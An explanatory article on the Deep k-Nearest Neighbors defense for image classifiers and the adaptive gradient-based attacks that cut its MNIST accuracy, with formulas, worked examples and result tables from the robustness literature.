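# Adaptive attacks on the Deep k-Nearest Neighbors defense

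## What is Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, and what protection was claimed for it?

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN) is a way of running an image classifier that checks every prediction against the training data. Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel proposed it in 2018, in part as a defense against images altered by an attacker to cause errors, and their first tests looked promising. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) then described an attack designed for DkNN. The attack cut accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, from 98.83% to 17.44% while changing no pixel by more than a fifth of the range from black to white.

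### Adversarial examples and the people who make them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. A person can usually still recognize what the altered image shows. The problem is older than deep learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace it to a 1988 paper and to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently showed how to use gradient optimization to find such inputs for neural networks and other models. The attacker defines a function that measures the classifier's error, computes how a small change in each pixel would affect it, and changes the pixels to increase the error.

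Whether a change counts as slight depends on how it is measured. Researchers scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and mostly use two measures, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives the standard definitions. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a change of 0.2 at every pixel has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.2 and an ℓ2 norm of 5.6, whereas turning a single pixel from black to white has a norm of 1 on both measures. An attack usually works within a budget, written ε, which is the largest change it may make in a stated norm. Neither norm matches human perception perfectly, which affects one of the claims about DkNN discussed later.

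A test of a defense must also specify what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model, its settings and its training data. Few real attackers know that much, but testing against one who does shows how well the defense works when nothing about it is secret. An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defense by someone who knows that defense.

Adaptive attacks became important because a failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust. The attack may just be poor. An earlier defense by Papernot and colleagues, defensive distillation, had lowered the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner wrote new attacks that found adversarial examples for every image they tried. Other defenses were more similar to DkNN. As Sitawarin and Wagner noted, these tried to detect adversarial examples by looking for statistical oddities in a network's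 hidden layers, and attackers who knew about the checks had got past many of them.

### A vote among neighbors at every layer

A k-nearest neighbors (kNN) classifier labels an input by a vote among the k training examples closest to it. It has no weights to train, since the stored examples are the model. It works passably on raw pixels for digits. Sitawarin and Wagner measured 95.74% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99.24% for a neural network.

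A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers, its representation of the image. Early layers respond to simple local patterns, and later ones to combinations of those patterns. The last layer gives one score per class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into values that add up to 1, and people often treat the largest value as the network's confidence. This confidence is a poor guide under attack because an attacker can often choose how high it will be for a wrong answer, as Papernot and Frosst (2019) point out in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, a later account of DkNN for a wider audience.

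DkNN keeps the network and its trained weights but replaces the final step of classification. The defender runs every training image through the network once and stores each layer's output. Papernot and McDaniel's model for MNIST has four such layers: three convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, and an output layer with ten units, one for each digit.

The network processes a new image x as usual and produces four representations. At each layer, DkNN looks up the k training images whose representations there are most similar to that of x. Papernot and McDaniel set k = 75 after a grid search. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two representations, which depends on their direction but not their length. (Euclidean distance between representations scaled to length 1 gives the same ranking.) Since an early layer can output tens of thousands of numbers,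 they sped up the search with locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts similar vectors into the same bucket and then searches only within that bucket.

Each neighbor brings along its training label. Write Ω_λ for the 75 labels found at layer λ. The nonconformity of x with a candidate label j is the number of neighbors, over all layers, whose label differs from j:

α(x, j) = Σ_λ |{ i ∈ Ω_λ : i ≠ j }|

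With four layers and 75 neighbors per layer, α ranges from 0, when every neighbor has label j, to 300, when none does.

A raw count like this is hard to interpret, because 40 dissenting neighbors might be ordinary on one dataset and alarming on another. DkNN therefore compares the count with a calibration set, a collection of labeled examples that played no part in training. Papernot and McDaniel held out 750 images for MNIST. For each one they computed the nonconformity with its correct label, which gave a list A of 750 scores showing how much disagreement is normal for genuine digits. The empirical p-value of label j for the new image is the share of those scores that are at least as high as its own:

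p_j(x) = |{ α ∈ A : α ≥ α(x, j) }| / |A|

The method comes from conformal prediction, a statistical framework that judges a new case by its rank among earlier ones.

DkNN computes this p-value for every class and returns three results:

- the prediction, which is the label with the highest p-value;
- the credibility, which is that highest p-value itself;
- the confidence, which is 1 minus the second-highest p-value.

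Confidence measures how well DkNN can rule out the second-ranked class. Credibility, which the defense depends on, measures how well the training data support the predicted class.

### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone submits a clean image of a 6. Of its 300 neighbors, 290 are 6s and 10 are 5s, so its nonconformity with the label "6" is 10. If 300 of the 750 calibration scores are at least 10, then p_6 = 300/750 = 0.4. Its nonconformity with the label "5" is 290, and if no calibration score is that high, p_5 = 0. DkNN predicts "6" with credibility 0.4 and confidence 1.

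An attacker now alters the image. At the first layer all 75 neighbors are still 6s, but at the other three layers all 225 are 5s. Of the 300 neighbors, 75 are not 5s and 225 are not 6s. If 15 of the 750 calibration scores are at least 75, then p_5 = 15/750 = 0.02. If again no calibration score reaches 225, then p_6 = 0. DkNN wrongly predicts "5", with credibility 0.02 and confidence 1.

| Invented case | Prediction | Dissenting neighbors | Calibration scores at least as high | Credibility |
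|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 6 | 6 | 10 of 300 | 300 of 750 | 0.4 |
| Attacked 6 | 5 | 75 of 300 | 15 of 750 | 0.02 |

A defender can tell the two images apart by credibility but not by confidence. Rejecting everything with credibility below 0.1, for example, would catch the attacked image and let the clean one through. The attacked image has low credibility even though three quarters of its neighbors agree with the wrong label, because genuine digits hardly ever have as many as 75 disagreeing neighbors. Credibility ranks an image against the calibration images and is not the probability that its label is right. An ordinary 6 can score 0.4, which means only that 40% of the calibration images have at least as many disagreeing neighbors.

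### Why this should make an attacker's work harder

In an ordinary adversarial example, a tiny change to the pixels has an effect that grows as the input passes through the network. The input's representation moves from among those of the correct class at the first layer to among those of the wrong class by the last. Papernot and Frosst illustrate this with an interactive figure. As the reader gradually strengthens the attack, the input moves toward training points of the wrong class first at the output layer, then at the middle layer, and finally at the first layer.

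DkNN uses that order. If an image's neighbors in the early layers are still 6s while the network outputs "5", credibility falls. Papernot and McDaniel argued that to get a wrong answer with high credibility, an attacker has to bring the image close to training data of the wrong class at every layer. The first layer should be the obstacle, because its output depends on simple features of the picture and the attacker has no earlier layers in which to build up a small change. Moving the image close to the wrong class at that layer should require changes that a person would notice.

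The argument is stronger for credibility than for accuracy, because an attacker who only wants a wrong prediction does not have to change the neighbors at every layer. In the invented example, all 75 neighbors in the first layer had the correct label, and DkNN still predicted "5".

### Accuracy against attacks on the plain network

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on MNIST and on two harder sets of color images: SVHN, which has house numbers from Google Street View, and GTSRB, which has 43 classes of traffic signs. Adding the neighbor search to the plain network barely changed its accuracy on clean images. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, and rose from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN and from 93.4% to 93.6% on GTSRB.

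They then made adversarial examples with three established attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the network's error. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change within ε; on MNIST it took 100 steps of 0.01. The ℓ2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that each classifier labeled correctly.

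| Dataset | Attack | Plain network | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM, ε = 0.25 | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM, ε = 0.25 | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | CW | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | BIM, ε = 0.05 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | CW | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | BIM, ε = 0.1 | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | CW | 3.0% | 74.5% |

DkNN is more accurate than the plain network in every row, so the claim that it recovers some accuracy holds for these attacks, but the amount varies greatly. Against BIM, it still misclassifies more than 80% of images on all three datasets, and Papernot and McDaniel themselves described the error rate as high.

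The CW rows probably overstate DkNN's robustness, because all three attacks targeted the plain network and ignored the neighbor search. CW looks for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the input, so it need not disturb the earlier layers any more than that takes. Papernot and McDaniel found that under CW, fewer of the neighbors carried the network's wrong label, which is likely why DkNN so often recovered the right one. The 94.4% therefore shows that adversarial examples made for one classifier mostly fail to fool another, but not how small a change would fool DkNN itself.

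### Credibility when the answer is wrong

Papernot and McDaniel put more weight on the claim that DkNN assigns low credibility to the adversarial examples it misclassifies. Such a defense can still be useful if it is often wrong, as long as it flags its wrong answers.

They first tested images that did not belong to the task but had not been made by an attacker. On letters in computer fonts, the MNIST model had a mean softmax confidence of 33% and a mean DkNN credibility of 6%. On digits rotated by 45 degrees, the figures were 31% and 9%. On photographs of animals and objects from CIFAR-10, the SVHN model had 52% confidence and 15% credibility. They also looked for test images where DkNN gave high credibility to a label other than the official one, and found several mislabeled digits and some ambiguous ones.

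Adversarial examples followed the same pattern. On traffic signs, the plain network misclassified most FGSM and BIM examples, often with a softmax confidence above 0.9, while DkNN gave most of them a credibility below 0.5. Papernot and Frosst describe credibility scores for BIM that peaked at around 0.2. A few adversarial examples received a credibility above 0.9, and for most of those DkNN had recovered the correct label.

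This claim is about detection, and Papernot and Frosst explicitly do not claim that DkNN makes the network itself more robust. DkNN leaves the network unchanged and changes only the chance of noticing its errors, which depends on where the defender sets the threshold and on how many clean images also fall below it. The attackers in these tests did not try to raise the credibility of their adversarial images.

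### The guide-image attack

Papernot and McDaniel ran one test against an attacker who knew about DkNN, including its training set. They adapted a technique from *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016), which showed how to alter an image so that a network's internal representation of it resembles that of a completely different picture, the guide image. In the 2016 paper, a change of at most 10 brightness levels out of 255 was usually enough. In that paper's test on 100 random pairs of photographs, which targeted a layer near the output, the network gave the altered image the guide's class in 95% of cases.

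Against DkNN the attack starts from the image x and looks for a training image x_g of another class whose first-layer representation is closest to that of x. It then searches for an altered image x′ that solves

minimize ‖f₁(x′) − f₁(x_g)‖ subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where f₁ is the output of the first layer. (Papernot and Frosst describe a targeted version, in which the attacker picks the wrong class in advance and takes the guide from it.) The reasoning is that later layers compute their outputs from the first one. If x′ resembles the guide there, it should go on resembling the guide all the way up, attract the guide's neighbors at every layer and end up with high credibility.

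The attack succeeded on 19.6% of the MNIST images at ε = 0.3 and on 70.0% of the SVHN images at ε = 0.1. Although a 70% success rate would normally count as breaking a defense, Papernot and McDaniel concluded that DkNN was robust to the adaptive attacks they had considered, because the successful images were either ambiguous or changed so much that they now showed a different class. If an altered 3 really has become an 8, then "8" is arguably the right answer. They also questioned the usual way of measuring robustness, since a limit on the size of a change doesn't keep it unnoticeable if an attacker can still redraw the digit.

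That last point is fair, but the claim about visible changes is based on inspecting grids of sample images, and on a single attack. The choice of layer may explain much of what the grids show. Sabour and colleagues had already found that they had to allow larger changes when they targeted layers close to the input. The first layer is only one step from the pixels, so an image that imitates another there will tend to look like it. An attack that worked differently might not cause such visible changes.

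It was also the only adaptive attack in the evaluation, and the designers of the defense devised it themselves. Such tests may miss attacks that would succeed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defenses whose designers had all attempted adaptive evaluations, and concluded that each defense must be tested with an attack tuned to it by hand.

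Sitawarin and Wagner found that the guide-image attack is weak because it tries to do more than is necessary. It tries to match one particular training image at one layer, and relies on the other layers matching as a result. To change the label DkNN chooses, an attack only needs a large share of the neighbors to belong to the wrong class, regardless of which training images they are or at which layers they appear.

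## How can a nearest-neighbor classifier be attacked with gradients?

An attacker needs to know how to change an image's pixels so that its nearest neighbors come from the wrong class. Against a neural network, the gradient provides that direction. A neighbor vote has no useful gradient because each training point counts as one full vote if it is among the k nearest and not at all otherwise. Most tiny changes to an image leave its set of neighbors the same, so the gradient is zero. Where a change does swap one neighbor for another, the vote count jumps and the gradient is undefined.

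Searching without gradients is practical only for very small k. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, describe how kNN divides the space of possible inputs into flat-sided regions, one for each set of k training points that can be the nearest, and gives every input in a region the same label. An exact attack could find the point closest to the original image in each region with a different label, then keep the closest of these points. Standard solvers handle a single region quickly, but there can be as many regions as there are ways to choose k points out of n training points. For 60,000 training images, the limit is 60,000 regions at k = 1, 1.8 billion at k = 2, and about 10²⁴⁹ at k = 75, the value DkNN uses. Yang and colleagues also give a faster version that searches only the regions around nearby training points with other labels, but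 it can miss the closest region. Neither version works directly on DkNN, because its regions have flat sides in the space of a layer's outputs but generally not in the space of pixels.

Sitawarin and Wagner designed their attacks for a white-box attacker who has the training set, the network's weights, the value of k, the distance measure and the calibration set. The calibration set lets the attacker compute exactly how DkNN would score an image during the attack.

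### Two attacks along a straight line

Two simple attacks came first, as points of comparison. One of them, the mean attack, averages the training images of each class, picks the wrong class whose average is closest to the input, and blends the input with that average. The altered image is (1 − c)x + cμ, where x is the input and μ is the average, and the attack uses binary search to look for the smallest c that makes the classifier wrong. It works on DkNN without modification because it doesn't use the classifier's inner workings. However, the image looks more like the wrong digit as c increases.

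The naive attack targets a smaller group of training images. At k = 1, it tries moving the input in a straight line toward each training image of another class until the label changes, and keeps the shortest of these moves. At larger k, there are too many possible groups to try, so it builds only one. It starts with the nearest training image of any wrong class, then repeatedly adds the image of that class closest to the group's current average, until the group contains half of k, rounded up. With k = 75, that is 38 images, a majority. The attack then moves the input toward the group's average until the label changes.

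Sitawarin and Wagner describe the k = 1 version as optimal, which is not quite right. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) explains that the smallest successful change at k = 1 is the distance to the nearest region belonging to a wrong-class training point, and the shortest way into that region need not lead straight toward the point. For example, suppose the input is at (0, 0), a right-class training point is at (0, 1) and a wrong-class one is at (2, 0). Moving the input straight toward the wrong-class point brings it to the boundary at (0.75, 0), where both training points are 1.25 away. The input can also reach the boundary at (0.6, −0.3), after moving only 0.67. This shorter route leads away from the right-class point as well as toward the wrong-class one, an idea that became important in later attacks.

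### Replacing the vote with a smooth function

A gradient attack needs a smooth function that falls as the vote shifts to the wrong class. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) presented such an attack on kNN for k = 1, although Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) later wrote, in the slides of their workshop talk *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbor*, that no previous work had attacked kNN directly. The 2016 attack gives each training point z a weight proportional to e^(−‖z − x‖²), where x is the input, so the nearest points count most, the others count a little, and the weighted vote has a gradient. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) note in *AdvKnn* that this does not suit large k. In a real vote with k = 75, the 75th neighbor counts as much as the first, whereas under this formula a point at distance 2 has about a twentieth of the weight of a point at distance 1.

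The 2019 gradient attack instead starts by choosing m training points near the input, which serve as guide points. In its simplest form it looks for a change δ that solves

minimize Σ_i w_i ‖x_i − (x + δ)‖²

within the allowed budget. Here x_i is the i-th guide point, and w_i is 1 if that point belongs to the wrong class the attacker is aiming for and −1 if it does not. Minimizing the sum draws the image toward the points with weight 1 and drives it away from the others.

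This function has a gradient, but it models a vote poorly. If all the guide points belong to the wrong class, the sum is smallest at their average, so the attack is another way of moving the image toward an average. The gradient also pulls hardest toward the farthest points, which are the least likely to become neighbors. The attacker does not need to bring the image close to every guide point. In Sitawarin and Wagner's example, with five guide points and k = 3, two are enough, but it is hard to know in advance which two.

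What matters is whether a guide point is closer than the image's k-th nearest neighbor. Call the distance to that neighbor η. A training point within η has a vote, however close it is, and a point beyond η has none, however far away it is. A function that equals 0 within η and 1 beyond it would count the missing votes exactly, but it is flat on both sides of the jump, so its gradient is again useless. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced it with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

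σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−su))

Here u is the distance to the guide point minus η, and s is the steepness of the curve. The attack now minimizes Σ_i w_i σ(‖x_i − (x + δ)‖ − η). When all the weights are 1, this is roughly the number of guide points still too far away to vote.

Suppose three guide points lie at distances 0.8, 1.3 and 1.9 from the image, with η = 1.0 and a steepness of 4, the value used in the 2019 experiments. The pull of a guide point is how fast its term in the sum falls as the image approaches it. The pull is 2r if the term is the squared distance r², and 4σ(1 − σ) if the term is the sigmoid σ.

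| Distance | Has a vote? | Pull under squared distance | Pull under the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | yes | 1.6 | 0.86 |
| 1.3 | no | 2.6 | 0.71 |
| 1.9 | no | 3.8 | 0.10 |

The farthest point accounts for almost half of the total pull under squared distance, but only about 6% under the sigmoid. Most of the pull now comes from the points near the threshold, so the attack mainly tries to win the vote of the point at 1.3 and keep the vote of the point at 0.8. A steeper curve would match the real vote more closely, but its gradient would be harder to follow. At a steepness of 40, the pull of the point at 1.3 drops to about 0.0002, and the attack would hardly move toward it.

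### Attacking all the layers at once

DkNN measures distances between representations, so the attack does the same and adds up the terms from every layer:

minimize Σ_i Σ_λ w_i · σ(‖f_λ(x_i) − f_λ(x + δ)‖₂ − η_λ)

subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the original image, δ is the change, and x + δ is the adversarial example.
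- x_i is a guide point, with i running from 1 to m, and w_i is its weight, 1 or −1.
- λ is the number of a layer, from 1 to 4 in the MNIST model, and f_λ is that layer's output, scaled to length 1 to match DkNN's cosine measure.
- η_λ is the distance at layer λ within which a training point has a vote.
- σ is the sigmoid with steepness s.
- ‖·‖₂ is Euclidean length. The p in the size limit is 2 or ∞, depending on the norm, and ε is the budget.

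For DkNN, Sitawarin and Wagner chose a single wrong class and used as guide points the 75 training images in it whose first-layer representations were closest to the input's. Because all the guide points come from one wrong class, every weight is 1. The sum has 300 terms, one for each guide point at each layer. The gradient of each term passes back through the network to the pixels, as in an attack on the network alone. Because the terms are added, a gain at one layer can make up for a failure at another.

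### Keeping the change within its budget

A plain gradient step can push a pixel out of range or exceed the budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, the attack avoids both with a change of variable that comes from Carlini and Wagner. Instead of adjusting a pixel directly, it adjusts an unrestricted number v and computes the pixel from it:

pixel = b_l + (b_u − b_l) · (tanh(v) + 1) / 2

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays between its lower bound b_l and its upper bound b_u, whatever the value of v. For example, with a budget of 0.2, a pixel that starts at 0.9 has bounds of 0.7 and 1.

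The ℓ2 norm depends on all the pixels together, so separate bounds for each pixel cannot enforce it. There the change of variable only keeps pixels between 0 and 1, and the attack adds a penalty to the function it minimizes:

c · max(0, ‖δ‖₂² − ε²)

The penalty is zero when the change is within the budget ε, and it discourages larger changes without ruling them out. A binary search adjusts the penalty's weight, c, over five rounds, raising it after a success to favor a smaller change and lowering it after a failure. In Carlini and Wagner's own attack, the constant multiplies the misclassification term instead, so they look for the smallest value that works. For their main ℓ2 tests, Sitawarin and Wagner set ε to 0, which penalizes any change, and acknowledged that the resulting changes might be larger than necessary.

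### Shortcuts in the 2019 attack

They also acknowledged several shortcuts. The threshold η should be recalculated at every step, because the k-th nearest neighbor changes as the image moves, but that would require a new neighbor search each time, so they fixed it at the average distance from a training image to its k-th nearest neighbor. If the true threshold is larger than this average, the attack keeps moving the image toward points that are already among its k nearest neighbors. If it is smaller, the attack eases off before the points are close enough to be among them. The guide points also stay the same throughout, even if other images of the wrong class become closer.

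Sitawarin and Wagner made little effort to tune the steepness or improve how they chose guide points. The attack ran for 400 steps and checked for success only at steps 320, 360 and 400, so it could miss a smaller change that had worked at step 100. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of their attack, they used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 steps each, a hundred times as many steps as five rounds of 400.

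These shortcuts cannot create false adversarial examples, because the smooth function only guides the search and an image counts as a success only if the real DkNN, with its hard vote, mislabels it. A failure is much less informative, because the shortcuts can make the attack miss adversarial examples that a better search might have found.

### The guide-image attack as a special case

The guide-image attack minimizes the first-layer distance between the altered image and its guide. Apart from whether the distance is squared, this is the simplest form of the gradient attack, with one guide point, one layer and no threshold. Each of these restrictions makes the attacker's task harder than necessary.

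Ties aside, DkNN predicts the label with the most neighbors across all layers, so an attack succeeds if 151 of the 300 neighbors share one wrong label. None of them has to come from the first layer, as in the invented example of the attacked 6.

Sitawarin and Wagner considered it intuitive but "excessively strict" to assume that later layers will follow the first. When the size of the change is limited, the altered image will usually not match the guide exactly, and later layers can magnify the remaining difference. Even a good match directly secures only the guide's own vote at each layer. The other votes depend on which training images surround the guide. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) picked the guide closest to the input to keep the change small, but that guide may lie near the border between two classes, where some of its neighbors belong to the class the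 attacker is trying to leave. The attack also has no threshold, so it keeps trying to bring the image closer to the guide even after the guide has become a neighbor, which adds no votes.

### The minimum-norm attack and other smooth substitutes

In 2020 Sitawarin and Wagner presented a stronger version, the minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that causes an error. It replaces the sigmoid with a ReLU, a function that returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. In the example above, applying a ReLU to distance minus η gives pulls of 0, 1 and 1. The point that already has a vote no longer exerts any pull, and the pull of the others does not fade with distance, so the search can make progress even when every guide point is far away. The ReLU also has no steepness to tune.

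A ReLU pulls as hard toward a distant point as toward one just outside the threshold, so the choice of guide points matters more. The new attack therefore recomputes both the guide points and η during the search. It also uses guide points from both classes, pulling the image toward those of the wrong class until they are within the threshold and pushing it away from those of the right class until they are outside. This lets the image move away from one class and toward the other, as on the shorter route in the two-point example. Because gradient descent can get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best, the attack runs from several starting points (three in the tests on plain kNN) and keeps the best result.

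Li and colleagues replaced the vote with a small network, a single fully connected layer, trained to imitate it. The network learns each class's share of the neighbors, not just the winning class. If 45 of an image's 75 neighbors are 5s and 30 are 6s, it should output 0.6 and 0.4. The shares matter because DkNN adds up votes over layers, so a class that comes second at one layer can still win overall. The attacker then runs FGSM or BIM on the network, with no guide points or thresholds, although the gradients are only as good as the imitation. Li and colleagues criticized the 2019 work for assuming that the smallest change lies on a straight line toward the center of a group of wrong-class points. This criticism applies to the mean and naive attacks but not to the gradient attack, which can change direction at every step.

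Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ASK*, compared the classes directly. At each layer their attack takes the K training points of every class that are closest to the input. It computes a score S for each class, the exponential of the average similarity between the altered image and those points, and then maximizes

−log( S_right / (S_right + Σ S_wrong) )

The value rises as the image moves away from its own class or toward any other, and a weighted sum combines the layers. The formula has no threshold, so it does not depend on exactly where a neighbor gains or loses its vote. Wang and colleagues designed it to work even if the attacker does not know k, or does not know which layers DkNN searches.

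## How much robustness did stronger attacks leave?

Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt DkNN for MNIST with the original 2018 network design and settings, including k = 75. They trained it on 60,000 images, used another 750 for calibration and attacked the remaining 9,250. Without an attack, it labeled 98.83% of those 9,250 images correctly. They counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker.

The table compares their gradient attack with the guide-image attack of 2018 and the simple mean attack. The last column is the average ℓ2 norm of the changes that succeeded. (The mean attack's figure, 4.408, also appears in the slides of Sitawarin and Wagner's talk.)

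| Attack on DkNN | Limit on the change | Accuracy left | Mean ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | none | 13.13% | 4.408 |
| Guide-image | ℓ∞ of 0.2 | 88.91% | 2.660 |
| Gradient | ℓ∞ of 0.2 | 17.44% | 3.476 |
| Guide-image | ℓ2 penalty, no fixed limit | 16.02% | 3.459 |
| Gradient | ℓ2 penalty, no fixed limit | 0.00% | 2.164 |
| Guide-image | ℓ2 of about 3.476 | 50.04% | 3.435 |
| Gradient | ℓ2 of about 3.476 | 0.59% | 3.375 |

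At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the guide-image attack lowered DkNN's accuracy by 10 percentage points and the gradient attack lowered it by 81. At 0.3, DkNN labeled no images correctly under the gradient attack, while its accuracy under the guide-image attack fell much more slowly. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from published defenses, uses 0.3 as the standard budget for MNIST, so the larger budget is not extreme. The guide-image attack had also done poorly on MNIST in 2018, so it is unlikely that Sitawarin and Wagner had simply built a more fragile copy of DkNN.

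An ℓ2 attack with no fixed limit can always succeed by turning one digit into another, so the size of the change matters as much as the accuracy. The gradient attack reduced accuracy more and made smaller changes. Sitawarin and Wagner also compared the attacks more evenly by holding both to roughly the average ℓ2 change of the ℓ∞ gradient attack. The guide-image attack then failed on half of the images, and the gradient attack on fewer than one in a hundred.

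Papernot and McDaniel had argued that successful attacks on DkNN redraw the digit. Some of the new ℓ2 examples fit that description. In one, the attack had partly erased the stroke that distinguishes a 6 from a 5, and some altered 4s had a closed top, like a 9. In most of the ℓ∞ examples, the attack instead spread faint changes over the whole image, and the digit looked the same to a human. Both pairs of researchers judged this by looking at samples, but the later samples are enough to show that an attack on DkNN can succeed without redrawing the digit.

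Sitawarin and Wagner also showed the five nearest neighbors at each layer for one image of a 6 that the attacks made the model classify as a 5. At the first layer, the neighbors of the successful adversarial examples were still mostly 6s. At the last layer, almost all were 5s. The first layer was supposed to make the attacks difficult, but the 5s from the other layers outnumbered its 6s.

Plain kNN on raw pixels was much more robust than DkNN to ℓ∞ attacks. At a budget of 0.2, the gradient attack lowered its accuracy only from 95.74% to 85.14%. Sitawarin and Wagner suspected that the budget was too small and that an ℓ∞ limit is a poor fit for a classifier that compares images by Euclidean distance. Wang and colleagues later used a stronger attack on kNN with k = 5 on MNIST pixels. At a budget of 60 brightness levels out of 255, or about 0.24, kNN still labeled 70.5% of images correctly. Much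 of DkNN's weakness in ℓ∞ therefore probably comes from the network, which can turn a small change in the pixels into a large change in the representation.

### A warning sign in the first evaluation

The 2018 results already suggested that the guide-image attack was a poor test. In Papernot and McDaniel's experiments on MNIST, BIM made DkNN mislabel 83.2% of images at ε = 0.25, although it did not take the neighbor search into account. Their adaptive guide-image attack succeeded on only 19.6% with a larger budget of 0.3. Even FGSM caused errors on 45.1% at 0.25. On SVHN, BIM caused errors on 82.1% of images at ε = 0.05, while the guide-image attack succeeded on 70.0% with twice that budget.

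An attacker who knows about a defense can always ignore it and run BIM. If an adaptive attack does worse than BIM, the attack is at fault, and its failures are weak evidence about the defense. Papernot and McDaniel did design the guide-image attack to do something harder than cause an error. It targeted only the first layer's representation, but they expected the later layers to follow, which would also raise credibility. This harder goal makes it a poor measure of accuracy under attack.

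In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which came out a month before the DkNN paper, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner wrote that anyone proposing a defense must try an adaptive attack against it. Papernot and McDaniel did so for DkNN. *Obfuscated Gradients* also recommended running many attacks and counting, for each image, the one that works best. By that rule, DkNN's accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 could be no higher than 16.8%, because every BIM image made at 0.25 also fits within 0.3. On SVHN at 0.1, it could be no higher than 17.9%.

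A year later, Papernot himself co-wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) with Carlini and seven others. They considered tests with only non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility" and asked researchers to work out why a defense might stop existing attacks, then adapt the attacks to get around it. One item on their checklist is to verify that adaptive attacks perform better than any other. The first evaluation of DkNN would have failed that check on both datasets.

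Sitawarin and Wagner's gradient attack reduced DkNN's accuracy to 17.44%, compared with 88.91% under the guide-image attack. They did not run BIM, which had already reduced accuracy to 16.8% at a budget of 0.25. The gradient attack did about as well with a budget one fifth smaller, a far smaller improvement than the drop from 88.91% suggests. The ℓ2 results changed more. In 2018, DkNN had correctly labeled 94.4% of the examples that the CW attack made for the plain network, whereas the ℓ2 gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 0%.

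Li and colleagues improved on BIM by giving it gradients from their imitation of the neighbor vote. This lowered DkNN's accuracy from 16.80% to 5.97% on MNIST (their introduction gives 5.71%), from 17.90% to 10.23% on SVHN, and from 16.28% to 12.88% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They compare their 5.71% with Sitawarin and Wagner's 17.44%, but the attack budgets appear to differ. Li and colleagues took their attack settings from the 2018 paper, which implies an ε of 0.25 for MNIST rather than 0.2.

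They also reported a mean ℓ2 change of 1.49, compared with 3.476 for the earlier attack. This is hard to reconcile with the next set of results, in which an attack built to find the smallest ℓ2 change needed 1.75 on average, because an ℓ∞ attack such as BIM is not designed to keep the ℓ2 norm small.

### How small a change is enough?

Accuracy under attack depends heavily on the budget the tester picks. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) instead measured the average ℓ2 change that causes an error. They attacked the first 100 MNIST test images that each classifier labeled correctly.

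The tests included networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means learning from adversarial examples, here with ℓ2 changes of up to 3. The tests also covered a design that searches for neighbors only at the last convolutional layer, and another, adapted from work by Dubey and colleagues, that compresses the outputs of the three convolutional layers into 64 numbers and uses those to search for neighbors.

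| Classifier | Clean accuracy | CW attack | Gradient attack (2019) | Minimum-norm attack (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 98.78% | 1.40 | – | – |
| Plain kNN, k = 5 | 96.71% | – | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| DkNN | 98.77% | – | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Single-layer kNN | 99.10% | – | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| Dubey design | 98.38% | – | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Adversarially trained network | 96.47% | 2.83 | – | – |
| DkNN on that network | 97.73% | – | 2.68 | 2.46 |
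| Single-layer kNN on that network | 98.71% | – | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| Dubey design on that network | 96.80% | – | 2.70 | 2.40 |

For scale, turning two pixels from black to white gives a norm of 1.41, turning three gives 1.73, and turning eight gives 2.83. Fooling the plain network took a change equivalent to about two pixels, fooling DkNN about three, and fooling the adversarially trained network about eight, though the real attacks spread the change over many more pixels. DkNN increased the necessary change by about 25%, while adversarial training doubled it but somewhat reduced clean accuracy.

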